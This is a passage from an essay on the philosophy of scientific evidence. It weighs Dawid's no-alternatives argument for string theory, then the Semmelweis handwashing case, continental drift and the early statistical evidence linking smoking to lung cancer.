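5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, the smaller number makes the search strictly more likely to fail, at some level of difficulty that could be the actual one, and H strictly more likely to be adequate.

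Write y<sub>i</sub> for the probability that there are i alternatives and d<sub>j</sub> for the probability that the difficulty is j. Let t<sub>i</sub> be the probability that H is adequate if there are i alternatives, and f<sub>ij</sub> the probability that the search fails if there are i alternatives and the difficulty is j. The first two assumptions allow one to write

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ d<sub>j</sub> y<sub>i</sub> y<sub>k</sub> (t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>)(f<sub>ij</sub> − f<sub>kj</sub>)

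where the sum runs over all i, j and k. By assumptions 3 and 4, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. By assumption 5, at least one term is positive. The left-hand side is therefore greater than zero, and dividing by P(F) gives P(T | F) > P(T). The result holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that is not certain.

The proof doesn't show how large the increase is. Suppose there are either no alternatives, with a probability of 20 per cent, or nine, with a probability of 80 per cent. If there are none, H is right, and if there are nine, H has one chance in ten. Before the search, H has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent. Suppose also that the problem is easy enough for physicists to have only a 10 per cent chance of missing all nine. If they find nothing, the probability of H becomes

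(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 74 per cent

If the problem is so hard that they had a 90 per cent chance of missing all nine, the same failure raises the probability of H only from 28 to 30 per cent. A failed search for a mechanism has the same limitation. If physicists began by thinking the easy and the hard problem equally likely, their failure should also make them 77 per cent sure that the problem is hard. Dawid and his co-authors accept that a failed search may support the difficulty of the problem as an explanation more than it supports H.

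The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the chance of there being no alternatives is 1 per cent instead of 20, a failed search on an easy problem raises the probability of H only from 11 to 18 per cent. The philosopher Tushar Menon has claimed that the argument becomes significant only if one tunes these numbers implausibly. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the numbers are reasonable in a field with a history of success, so the argument depends heavily on the field's track record.

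*Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, a note from an empiricist point of view, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept this kind of confirmation. The mathematics is sound, but an empiricist can refuse to assign any probability to the number of theories nobody has thought of.

### Ellis, Silk and Rovelli object

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, the physicists Ellis and Silk (2014) accused Dawid and others of "moving the goalposts". They held that a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific, and pointed to elegant theories that turned out to be wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's vortex theory, in which atoms were knots in the aether. They also argued that physicists may not have found the alternatives to string theory yet, or that the premise that a single theory must cover all the forces could be mistaken, since gravity may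 be a feature of spacetime and unlike the others.

I think the objection about the premise is stronger. Y counts only theories that meet certain constraints, and those constraints may be wrong. If there is an even chance that they are right, and H fails if they are wrong, then every figure in the example halves. Even a proof that no alternatives exist would give H a probability of only 50 per cent.

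Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, makes the same point with a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, which he helped to found. It describes gravity in quantum terms without trying to unify it with the other forces. Its supporters also call it the "only game in town", given their own assumptions. Rovelli complains that the Bayesian use of "confirmation" blurs the difference between theories that people trust with their lives and theories that are still speculative. He cites medicine as a contrast, which he thinks succeeded largely because doctors checked statistically whether remedies worked and stopped trusting arguments that the remedies ought to work.

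Dawid agrees that only tests can settle whether a theory is true, and says that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively confirmed without them. His best defence is in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference. In the late 1990s, two teams measured distant exploding stars and found a pattern suggesting that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Nobody doubted the measurements, but it took several years to rule out other explanations. To accept the conclusion, astronomers had to infer that there was probably no convincing alternative because none had been found. Dawid argues that if this reasoning is legitimate when data exist, it should count for something when they don't.

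I think he is right that it counts for something. But the astronomers had a surprising measurement that any alternative had to explain, and most candidates failed. String theorists have no such measurement, so a rival needs only to be consistent and to fit what older theories already explain.

Dawid adds that the method can itself be tested. It becomes more credible each time physicists trust a theory for the kind of reasons he describes and an experiment then confirms it, and less credible each time such a theory fails. Ellis replied that Dawid had made a good case, but he still objected to using such arguments for other universes that nobody could ever observe.

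### Supersymmetry as a test

Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known type of particle has a heavier partner. String theory implies it, and from the late 1980s many physicists expected to find the partners once colliders were powerful enough. One reason, known as "naturalness", was that without new particles at moderate energies, the low mass of the Higgs boson seemed to require a very precise cancellation between large numbers.

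Sekmen (2025) recalls in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* that physicists at CMS, one of the LHC's two largest detectors, greeted the first data with "high expectations". They ran dozens of searches on collisions from 2015 to 2018 and found no significant deviation from the existing theory. At the other large detector, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) reported in *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* that it had excluded supersymmetric partners of the gluon with masses below 2,250 GeV and partners of quarks with masses up to 1,700 GeV in the models it tested.

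Rovelli thinks this lowers the probability of string theory "dramatically". The size of the drop depends on how firmly string theory predicted partners at these energies. Suppose the LHC had a 95 per cent chance of finding them if string theory is right and a 10 per cent chance if it is wrong. Finding nothing then cuts the theory's odds to about an eighteenth of what they were. If the first chance was only 50 per cent, the odds fall to a little over half of what they were. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, say that string theory does not seem to favour partners at low energies in particular, which would make the drop small.

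They also calculated what three imaginary physicists should think about low-energy supersymmetry itself:

| Physicist | Probability before the LHC | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 82 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Moderate | 69 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Pessimist | 22 per cent | 19 per cent |

The drop is modest partly because the LHC also found a Higgs boson as light as supersymmetry requires, and partly because the later figures include "split" supersymmetry, in which some partners are much heavier than others. That version survives the searches, but it no longer explains the Higgs boson's low mass. Ellis and Silk had warned in 2014 that supporters could always say the partners were too heavy to appear at the energies probed.

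The result complicates the track record even if it does little harm to string theory. Naturalness isn't one of Dawid's three arguments, so he can decline to count supersymmetry as a failure of his method. But then he needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which theories count. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) raises a similar doubt about the successes, describing general relativity and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, as awkward to include. If the Higgs mechanism counts as a success and supersymmetry as a failure, the record is too mixed to be strong evidence for the method.

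### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Gizmodo's *What Ever Happened to String Theory?* collected statements from supporters and critics of the theory. Schwarz wrote that much of the field was convinced it was on the right track. Peter Woit, a mathematician and long-standing critic, called the unified theory long dead. Rovelli said that after fifty years string theory still had no well-defined set of equations.

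Vafa pointed to new data on dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion. In 2019 he and his colleagues had proposed a string-based model in which dark energy weakens over time. Surveys published in 2024 and 2025 found evidence that it does, and Vafa says the model fits their data best. The model's prediction could have failed, but string theory suggested the model without requiring it. Theorists could have given up the model and kept string theory, so the survey results support the model more than they support string theory.

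Other physicists have tried to turn the failed search for alternatives into a proof. They start from general principles, such as that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, and work out which formulas for particle collisions are possible. In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assumed "ultrasoftness", roughly, that collisions at very high energies almost never concentrate that energy at a point. This assumption and a few minimal conditions ruled out every formula except Veneziano's and its counterpart for closed strings. Woit called the approach "sophistry" because physicists already knew that strings are ultrasoft.

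In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two collaborators derived Veneziano's formula without that assumption, as Wolchover reports. They instead assumed the largest possible amount of supersymmetry, which our world doesn't show, and used an approximation that leaves out rarer kinds of collision. *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026), from October, takes a third approach and again finds that the formula is unique only under an added assumption about softness.

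These proofs are stronger evidence than a failed search, which could be due to a lack of cleverness. But they apply only to theories that meet their assumptions, which critics dispute. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach, told Wolchover that spacetime at the smallest distances may be so far from flat that such collisions have no meaning there. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, answered that any full theory of quantum gravity should still predict what happens in flat space.

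In a recent essay, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid writes that the arguments for string theory "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago". That is fair for the argument about alternatives, which has become stronger, but none of these arguments is a test of the theory.

### What makes a theory well supported

Gravity and string theory differ most in the kind of evidence behind them.

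| Source of support | Gravity | String theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions that could have failed | The shape of the Earth, the extra turning of Mercury's orbit | No distinctive prediction has passed a test |
| Agreement between independent measurements | Falling stones and the Moon's orbit | None so far; the black-hole result compares two calculations |
| Few adjustable parts | One constant, G | At least 10<sup>500</sup> ways to curl up the extra dimensions |
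| Rivals eliminated | Whirlpools of fluid did not fit the planets' motions | Uniqueness proofs that depend on disputed assumptions |

Bayes' rule shows why a theory with enough adjustable parts to fit almost any result gains little support from fitting the one observed. Suppose one theory implies that a quantity lies between 42 and 44, while another allows any value from 0 to 100 equally well. If the measurement is 43, a result in the 42 to 44 range was almost certain on the first theory and had about a 2 per cent chance on the second, which gives a Bayes factor of 50 in favour of the first. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, cautions that such comparisons depend on the range one assumes. If the second theory had allowed anything from 0 to 1,000, the factor would be 500.

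The table does not list supplying a mechanism as a kind of support. Newton's law had every kind listed without one, so a mechanism is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because the vortex theory described in detail what atoms were made of and turned out to be wrong. Strings may well exist, but nobody currently has independent evidence that they do, and Huygens's fluid had the same problem. A proposed mechanism adds support when it leads to further testable predictions.

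### Where falsifiability fits

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as a way to tell science from other kinds of claim, but it works poorly for that purpose. At a workshop on string theory in Munich in 2015, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci pointed out that astrology isn't a science, even though it is falsifiable and tests have refuted it many times. The historian Helge Kragh added that Popper himself saw value in speculation that nobody could yet test. Many nineteenth-century physicists feared that atoms would always be beyond the reach of experiment.

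Falsifiability matters more as a condition for gaining support. The probability of a theory before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not-D) × P(not-D)

If a result would make a theory more probable, the absence of that result must make it less probable. So if no result could count against a theory, no result could support it either. This is why Ellis and Silk's question about what evidence would persuade a supporter to abandon the theory is a good one, although a result that would only lower the supporter's confidence is enough.

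An association can meet this condition without any mechanism, because anyone can look for it in a new sample, as researchers did with magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia.

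## Childbed fever and continental drift: findings resisted for want of a mechanism

People who think it a mistake to demand a mechanism often cite two findings that they say were rejected for lack of one. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor working in Vienna, had his colleagues wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and far fewer of their patients died after childbirth. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Both men were largely right, and most of their colleagues rejected their ideas. But both had proposed a mechanism, and their critics had other objections as well.

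### Two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever, an infection that can follow childbirth, killed many women in hospitals in the 19th century. Vienna's maternity hospital had two clinics, and from about 1840 medical students trained in one and midwives in the other. The death rates below are the historian Irvine Loudon's, from the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*.

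| Period | Arrangement | Deaths per 1,000 births, students' clinic | Deaths per 1,000 births, midwives' clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1784–1822 | Undivided hospital, no routine autopsies | 13 | – |
| 1823–1832 | Undivided hospital, routine autopsies | 53 | – |
| 1833–1838 | Two clinics, with students and midwives in both | 64 | 56 |
| 1840–1846 | Students and midwives in separate clinics | 98 | 36 |
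| 1848 | Students and doctors wash in chlorine | 13 | 13 |
| 1848–1859 | Washing continues, at least officially | 36 | 31 |

The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived, so the two groups should have been similar. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) calls this an almost random allocation, although the students' clinic admitted patients four days a week and the midwives' clinic three. With 42,795 births between 1840 and 1846, chance could not explain the gap between the clinics. The gap had also been small until the hospital separated the students from the midwives.

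Many doctors blamed "epidemic influences", vague atmospheric changes thought to cause fever across whole districts. Carl Hempel, who made the case famous among philosophers in 1966, stresses Semmelweis's reply that such influences would hardly have spared the midwives' clinic for years, or the rest of the city. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) points out that this reply was not decisive, because textbooks allowed that the atmosphere might act only in combination with local conditions. So Semmelweis also compared the same months in different years. The January death rate in the students' clinic, for example, was 20.84 per cent in 1842 and 3.21 per cent in 1847. Every month had high death rates in some years and low ones in others, so the fever did not follow the seasons.

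Semmelweis tested overcrowding in a similar way. In January 1846, the busiest month, the students' clinic had 336 births and 13.39 per cent of the mothers died. The death rate was higher in 24 quieter months. The midwives' clinic was also the more crowded of the two, because women tried to avoid the students' clinic. Scholl notes that this counts against crowding as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, since crowding might do all its harm above some threshold.

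Other explanations could be tested by changing conditions in the clinics. Some people thought women were dying of fear brought on by the bell a priest rang as he passed through the students' clinic to give the last rites. Semmelweis asked him to stop ringing it, but the death rate stayed the same. The hospital halved the number of medical students, whom some suspected of examining women roughly. The death rate fell, but the improvement vanished within three months. The authorities also exchanged the two clinics' wards. According to Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician whose article Kadar and Croft (2020) translate in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, the death rate remained high in the students' clinic after the move.

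In 1847 the pathologist Jacob Kolletschka died after a cut to his finger during an autopsy, and his body showed the same changes as those of the dead mothers. Students went straight from autopsies to examining women in labour, while pupil midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the students' hands carried "cadaverous particles", which entered the women's blood and caused the fever.

### What the washing showed

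At the end of May 1847 Semmelweis began requiring staff and students to wash in chlorine before they entered the ward. In 1848, the first full year of washing, 45 of 3,556 mothers in the students' clinic died, or 12.7 per 1,000. The rate in the midwives' clinic also fell, from 36.2 in 1840–1846 to 13.3, so 1848 was a good year in any case. If the rate in the students' clinic had merely fallen in the same proportion, it would have been

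98.4 × 13.3 / 36.2 = 36 per 1,000

The actual rate was about a third of that. A mild year could explain the improvement the clinics shared, but it could not easily explain why the gap between them closed.

The first reports made a weaker case. In a December 1847 editorial, the physician Ferdinand von Hebra contrasted a death rate of 18 per cent before the handwashing with 2.45 per cent after it. Kadar and Croft show that the higher figure covered only April and May. The rate had already been below 4 per cent from January to March, before the handwashing began. It was probably about 7.8 per cent for January to May, against 3.04 per cent for the rest of the year. Johann Klein, Semmelweis's superior, put the earlier rate at only 5.6 per cent and thought the difference was natural variation. Lynøe and colleagues trace Klein's figure to a probable error in the number of February births, which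 was given as 912 instead of 312.

The fever also came back that autumn. In October staff examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her fell ill. Semmelweis had allowed staff to wash with soap and water between patients, but now he required chlorine before every examination. He also widened his theory of the fever's source from corpses to any "decaying animal-organic matter". This was a sensible response to new evidence, although a sceptic could have seen it as an attempt to rescue a theory that had just failed.

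### Why doctors objected

Kadar and Croft think the main objection was that the fall in deaths after the washing began might have had another cause. When Wieger published the figures for 1848 the following year, a Paris medical journal replied in an editorial that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance". The editorial added that epidemics of childbed fever were known to fluctuate unpredictably. Semmelweis could have answered this without a mechanism, by using a longer run of figures or trials in other hospitals, and the comparison with the midwives' clinic was already a partial answer.

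Other critics did attack the mechanism. Professor Levy in Copenhagen argued that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. That would be a good argument about an ordinary poison, and it resembles the case against homeopathy. But it does not apply to bacteria, because they multiply and a few can be enough to start a fatal infection.

Bernard Seyfert doubted that decaying matter could pass from the womb into the blood of a healthy woman. Semmelweis tested his theory by putting pus and other infected fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits, and seven developed changes like those in the dead mothers. Friedrich Scanzoni replied that such crude treatment would make any animal ill. Scholl thinks this objection was reasonable because Semmelweis used large amounts, kept changing his method and apparently had no untreated rabbits for comparison. Wieger also tried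 the experiment but could not infect his animals.

Scholl thinks Semmelweis experimented on rabbits to demonstrate the mechanism, while Kadar and Croft think he wanted to show that the fall in hospital deaths was no coincidence. A good experiment would have done both, because if the fall were due to chance, it would give no reason to expect rabbits to become ill.

Semmelweis also claimed more than his figures supported. He held that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever, when doctors usually blamed several causes, including bad air and emotional shock. The figures showed only that handwashing removed most of the excess deaths in one clinic. His theory also implied that doctors had killed thousands of their patients, which gave them a strong motive to reject it. He published his full account only in 1860, in a treatise of more than 500 pages that Loudon describes as clear in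 parts and muddled and bellicose in others.

Some historians and philosophers have therefore questioned the story of a brilliant scientist and his foolish colleagues. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers take him for, so it is not very puzzling that people rejected his views. According to Kadar and Croft, she also thinks it hurt him that he had twice before claimed to have found the only cause. They reply that he never published those earlier claims.

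The resistance seems most reasonable in early 1848, when outsiders had seven months of uneven results to judge by. It was harder to justify a year later, once they could compare a full year's figures from both clinics.

Even the effect of the rejection is disputed. Loudon says Semmelweis had very little influence on obstetric practice, which changed only in the 1880s, when hospitals adopted the antiseptic methods of the surgeon Joseph Lister. Lynøe and colleagues say many doctors who rejected the theory did adopt the handwashing. In Vienna, Semmelweis's successor Carl Braun opposed the theory but seems to have kept some of the practices, according to *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as assistant*. Doctors who adopted the handwashing while rejecting the theory acted much as the black-box stance recommends.

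### Had Semmelweis established a cause?

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson used the episode to support the view now called Evidential Pluralism. They wrote that the link between contamination and the fever "was not accepted until backed up by mechanistic evidence", which came with the germ theory of disease.

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, asks whether the demand for a mechanism is meant to describe what doctors did or what they should have done. If it only describes what they did, the doctors may have been wrong. If it is a standard for good reasoning, then had nobody ever discovered germs, doctors would have been right to treat the benefit of washing in chlorine as unestablished, even if hospital after hospital had found that it saved lives. Broadbent thinks such a standard would lead to deaths, and that it did if it was the reason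 people ignored Semmelweis.

Scholl distinguishes between direct and indirect evidence. Semmelweis changed whether people washed in chlorine, so his results bear directly on the claim that washing prevents deaths, but only indirectly on the claim that cadaverous matter causes the fever. If traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands had somehow cured the women, the death rates would have looked the same.

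Broadbent's argument is convincing about hand-washing, which had strong support by the end of 1848 whatever the explanation. But the claim that cadaverous matter caused the fever needed evidence about a mechanism, and the rabbit experiments were too weak to provide it. The claim was also partly wrong, because the cause is bacteria, which corpses can carry but which need not come from decaying matter.

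Russo and Williamson can reply that a good enough trial is evidence that some mechanism exists. This reply makes their position more plausible, but also closer to Broadbent's. Scholl adds that doctors did not have to wait for germ theory. In 1850, a careful demonstration that decaying matter produces the same disease might have been enough of a mechanism.

Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, notes that it is hard to determine the right description of such an episode, and places more weight on theoretical arguments. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Semmelweis might have succeeded if he had left out his theory and presented only the handwashing and the death rates.

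### Wegener's evidence

Wegener also began with patterns that needed explaining. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and so do some of their ancient rocks. According to the magazine Skeptic, fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile, are found in lake beds in Brazil and South Africa, and those of *Glossopteris*, an extinct seed fern, are found across the southern continents. Traces of an ice age about 280 million years ago were scattered over almost half the Earth, even in hot deserts. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* explains that these traces clustered around the South Pole when Wegener put the continents back together on his map.

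The usual explanation for the fossils was that land had once connected the continents and later sunk. But gravity measurements had shown that continents float on denser rock, a principle known as isostasy, so a continent could not easily sink to become ocean floor. According to Oreskes's *Continental Drift*, Wegener reconciled the fossils with isostasy by proposing that the continents had moved sideways.

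In 1933 the geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed a rival explanation, in which narrow land bridges like the Isthmus of Panama had repeatedly risen and sunk. Oreskes calls this ad hoc, because the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. The bridges also did little to explain past ice in what are now hot deserts. Many American geologists still accepted the explanation.

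Some of Wegener's evidence was poor. He relied on longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year, whereas the true rate is a few centimetres. Critics were right to reject those measurements.

### Forces too weak to move a continent

Wegener suggested two forces that might move the continents. The Earth's rotation pushes them very slightly towards the equator, and the Moon and Sun might drag them westwards through the tides. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected in the 1920s that both forces were far too weak. He argued that tides strong enough to move the continents would almost stop the Earth's rotation within a few years.

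A rough calculation shows the problem with the push towards the equator, which is only about a millionth of a continent's weight. Take a continent that is 5,000 kilometres long and made of rock with a density of 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre. Suppose that nothing underneath resists its movement, so that the whole push builds up at its leading edge. The pressure there is

10<sup>-6</sup> × 2,800 × 9.8 × 5,000,000 ≈ 140,000 pascals

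This is about 1.4 times atmospheric pressure, while crushing granite takes more than a thousand atmospheres. Wegener needed the force to fold the rocks of a mountain range, and it was too weak to do so.

Jeffreys was right about these forces, but ruling them out did not rule out every other cause of drift. If s is the probability that these forces are responsible, given that continents drift, ruling them out multiplies the odds of drift by 1 − s. With s at 30 per cent, the odds fall to 70 per cent of what they were. Wegener did not rely heavily on these forces, and wrote in 1929 that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared.

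Ruling out every possible mechanism for drift requires a general principle, and Jeffreys had one. He believed that the rock under the continents was too strong to let them move at all. Earthquake waves did seem to show that the Earth's interior was solid and rigid. If that meant the interior could never flow, no force could have moved the continents.

But there was evidence that the rock beneath the continents could flow. Scandinavia has been rising since the thick ice that covered it melted, so the rock below must be moving. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that the same rock could be rigid during the brief shock of an earthquake but flow over millions of years. Glacier ice behaves similarly. It cracks under a hammer but creeps downhill.

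Holmes also proposed a better driving force. Heat from radioactive elements would keep the rock of the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, slowly circulating. The rock would rise under mid-ocean ridges, sink at deep trenches and carry the continents along. Geologists now accept mantle convection as the cause of continental movement, although they have changed many of the details. Jeffreys rejected drift until his death in 1989.

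### Why geologists rejected drift and later accepted it

Oreskes says the standard account, that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism, "is false". Besides Holmes, the American Reginald Daly suggested that continents slide downhill on a glassy layer, and the Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the layer beneath them. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause, but opposition continued, especially in the United States.

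Oreskes has also argued that geologists accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, without knowing their causes. By the late 19th century, scratched bedrock and boulders far from their source had convinced most of them that ice had once covered much of Europe and North America. Strong evidence that changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages came only in 1976. So a missing mechanism cannot be the whole reason for rejecting drift. The cases differ, though, in that some geophysicists thought they had a strong argument that drift was impossible, while nobody had one against ice ages.

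According to Oreskes, American geologists were hostile to drift partly because they valued weighing several hypotheses against one another, and Wegener seemed to have started with his answer and then collected evidence for it. They also interpreted the past by assuming that conditions had been much like today's, and drift called that assumption into question.

The third reason for resisting continental drift was that it conflicted with a theory that had worked well. American surveyors had predicted small variations in gravity very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. If continents had pushed against each other, the crust would have been thicker in some places than in others, which did not fit that assumption. The surveyors' data were good, but they did not rule out a rival version of isostasy that explained mountains by the thickness of the crust.

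New measurements reopened the debate in the 1950s. Some rocks contain minerals that record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when the rock formed. British geophysicists found that the magnetism in old rocks did not point to the present magnetic poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on different continents should have pointed to the same pole. By the end of the decade, results from India and Australia favoured moving continents.

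The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of convection and proposed that new ocean floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. Three geophysicists, Lawrence Morley in Canada and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading ocean floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism on both sides of a ridge. The last full reversal was about 780,000 years ago. If each side moves 2 centimetres a year, the boundary from that reversal should now lie

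780,000 × 0.02 metres = 15,600 metres

or about 16 kilometres, from the ridge. Ships had already collected large amounts of magnetic data, and by 1966 the data had confirmed the prediction. Geologists soon combined drift and spreading into plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid moving plates.

This history does not fully support either side. Holmes's mechanism had failed to win over the sceptics for thirty years, so a plausible mechanism was not enough. But the magnetic stripes were also evidence about the mechanism, because they recorded one of its steps, the formation and spreading of new ocean floor. A supporter of Evidential Pluralism can therefore cite the same episode in support of that view.

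### The cost of waiting

Geologists could wait for better evidence. They lost time and missed some promising research, but nobody died because they taught that the continents were fixed. Doctors in Vienna had to decide at once whether to wash their hands, because waiting meant carrying on as before while patients were dying.

Doctors could have justified washing their hands in chlorine without being sure that it worked. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that it works, multiplied by the benefit, outweighs the burden. Between 1840 and 1846, the students' clinic had about 62 more deaths per 1,000 births than the midwives' clinic. With about 3,500 births a year, closing that gap would have saved about 220 women annually. A doctor who gave the washing only a 5 per cent chance of working should have expected it to save about 11 lives a year, and it would have required only some chlorine,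 a few minutes and perhaps sore hands.

The same reasoning may not justify an expensive or harmful measure. Discussing smoking, Wilde points out that misplaced health measures cost money and can damage public trust in later advice. Too much confidence in a precaution can also distract people from the real cause. These were not strong reasons against handwashing, but they would matter if the remedy were a dangerous drug or the closure of a hospital.

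Taking the precaution would also have produced better evidence than waiting for a mechanism. Other maternity hospitals could have introduced handwashing in one ward before another and compared the deaths, without knowing what was on the doctors' hands.

The delay over scurvy was even longer. The naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. Both sailors who ate citrus fruit recovered within a week, yet the British navy took more than forty years to supply it. Lynøe and colleagues report the view that Lind had too little authority, especially compared with Captain Cook, who favoured malt and sauerkraut. Two patients are weak evidence compared with thousands of births, but fruit cost little to try on the next ship. If the navy had waited to learn how the fruit worked, sailors would have gone without it until the 1930s, when chemists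 identified vitamin C.

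## Smoking and lung cancer: a cause accepted on statistics

England and Wales officially recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis and an ageing population could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. The main suspected causes were polluted air and tobacco. According to *Medicine and the Public*, Ernest Kennaway's research had linked the disease to cigarettes by 1947, but it carried little weight because it rested on correlations, which people did not yet regard as legitimate explanations. By 1964 an official American committee had declared smoking a cause of lung cancer, mostly on correlational evidence.

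### Doll and Hill's hospital patients

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill reported a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have a disease with that of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung-cancer patients from twenty London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

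Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers. Of the 649 men without cancer, 27 were. The odds ratio is

(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14

The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare, so smoking men appeared to have about fourteen times the risk of non-smokers. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on two patients, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million times. Among women, 19 of the 60 with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 32 of the 60 without it.

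Risk also rose with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill estimated how many Londoners smoked each amount and compared these estimates with how much their patients smoked. They put the risk at about 6 times that of a non-smoker for people who smoked 3 cigarettes a day, 26 times for 20 a day and 65 times for 60 a day, but called these figures speculative.

Interviewers who suspected tobacco might have pressed the cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer, and those diagnoses turned out to be wrong. Only 8 per cent of these patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25 per cent of the patients who really had the disease and 10 per cent of everyone else. If the interviewers' beliefs had distorted the answers, the 209 should have reported smoking about as much as the lung-cancer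 patients.

Doll and Hill first concluded that the association was real, then asked what produced it. They argued that lung cancer could not have made people smoke, because the patients had started smoking before they had any symptoms. They also could not think of a common cause that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease, although "as to the nature of the carcinogen we have no evidence". The only carcinogen chemists had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and the evidence that arsenic causes lung cancer was weak.

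### The cohort studies

A case-control study depends on what sick people remember, whereas in a cohort study researchers record people's habits first and then wait to see who falls ill. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), US Surgeon General Leroy Burney summarised three large cohort studies.

| Researchers | People followed | Yearly lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 non-smokers | Yearly lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 smokers |
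| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doll and Hill | 40,701 British doctors; first four and a half years | 7 | 47 (light), 86 (moderate), 166 (heavy) |
| Hammond and Horn | 187,783 white American men aged 50 to 69; 44 months | 12.8 | 127.2 |
| Dorn | About 249,000 holders of US government life insurance; two and a half years | – | About ten times the non-smokers' rate |

The British figures came from only 84 deaths, but the American Cancer Society's researchers, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, counted 249 lung-cancer deaths among men who had smoked only cigarettes. There would have been about 25 if these men had died of lung cancer at the same rate as non-smokers.

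People who gave up smoking had a lower risk of lung cancer than those who continued. In Hammond and Horn's data on the best-documented cases, the annual death rate was about 157 per 100,000 among men who smoked a pack or more a day, about 60 among men who had smoked as much but had stopped at least ten years earlier, and 3.4 among men who had never smoked.

In 1954, Hammond and Horn were ready to call smoking a cause of lung cancer, according to the American Cancer Society's *The study that helped spur the US stop smoking movement*.

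### Fisher's genetic explanation

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had developed much of the theory of randomised experiments, accepted that smoking was associated with lung cancer but disputed that it was the cause. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) objected that people had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, not that a mechanism was missing. He called himself "the last person to attack evidence for being merely statistical".

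Fisher recalled that Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples, yet nobody thought the apples caused the divorces. Randomly assigning people to smoke or not would remove this kind of doubt, since neither a person's genes nor a developing cancer can influence the roll of a die. Fisher accepted that nobody could force a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. But he thought that nineteen studies without random assignment only repeated the same kind of evidence.

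He offered two other explanations. One was reverse causation. Lung cancer develops over many years, and slight inflammation in its early stages might lead people to smoke for comfort. Doll and Hill's point about symptoms does not fully answer this, since the inflammation could come before any symptoms. But many patients started smoking decades before they fell ill, so the inflammation would have had to begin in their youth.

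Fisher thought it more likely that a person's genes influenced both smoking and cancer. Inbred strains of mice get cancer at different rates, so genes can affect cancer. He also cited a study of the smoking habits of identical and fraternal twins as evidence that genes affect smoking. These findings made a common genetic cause possible, but did not show that the same genes affect both smoking and cancer, or how strongly.

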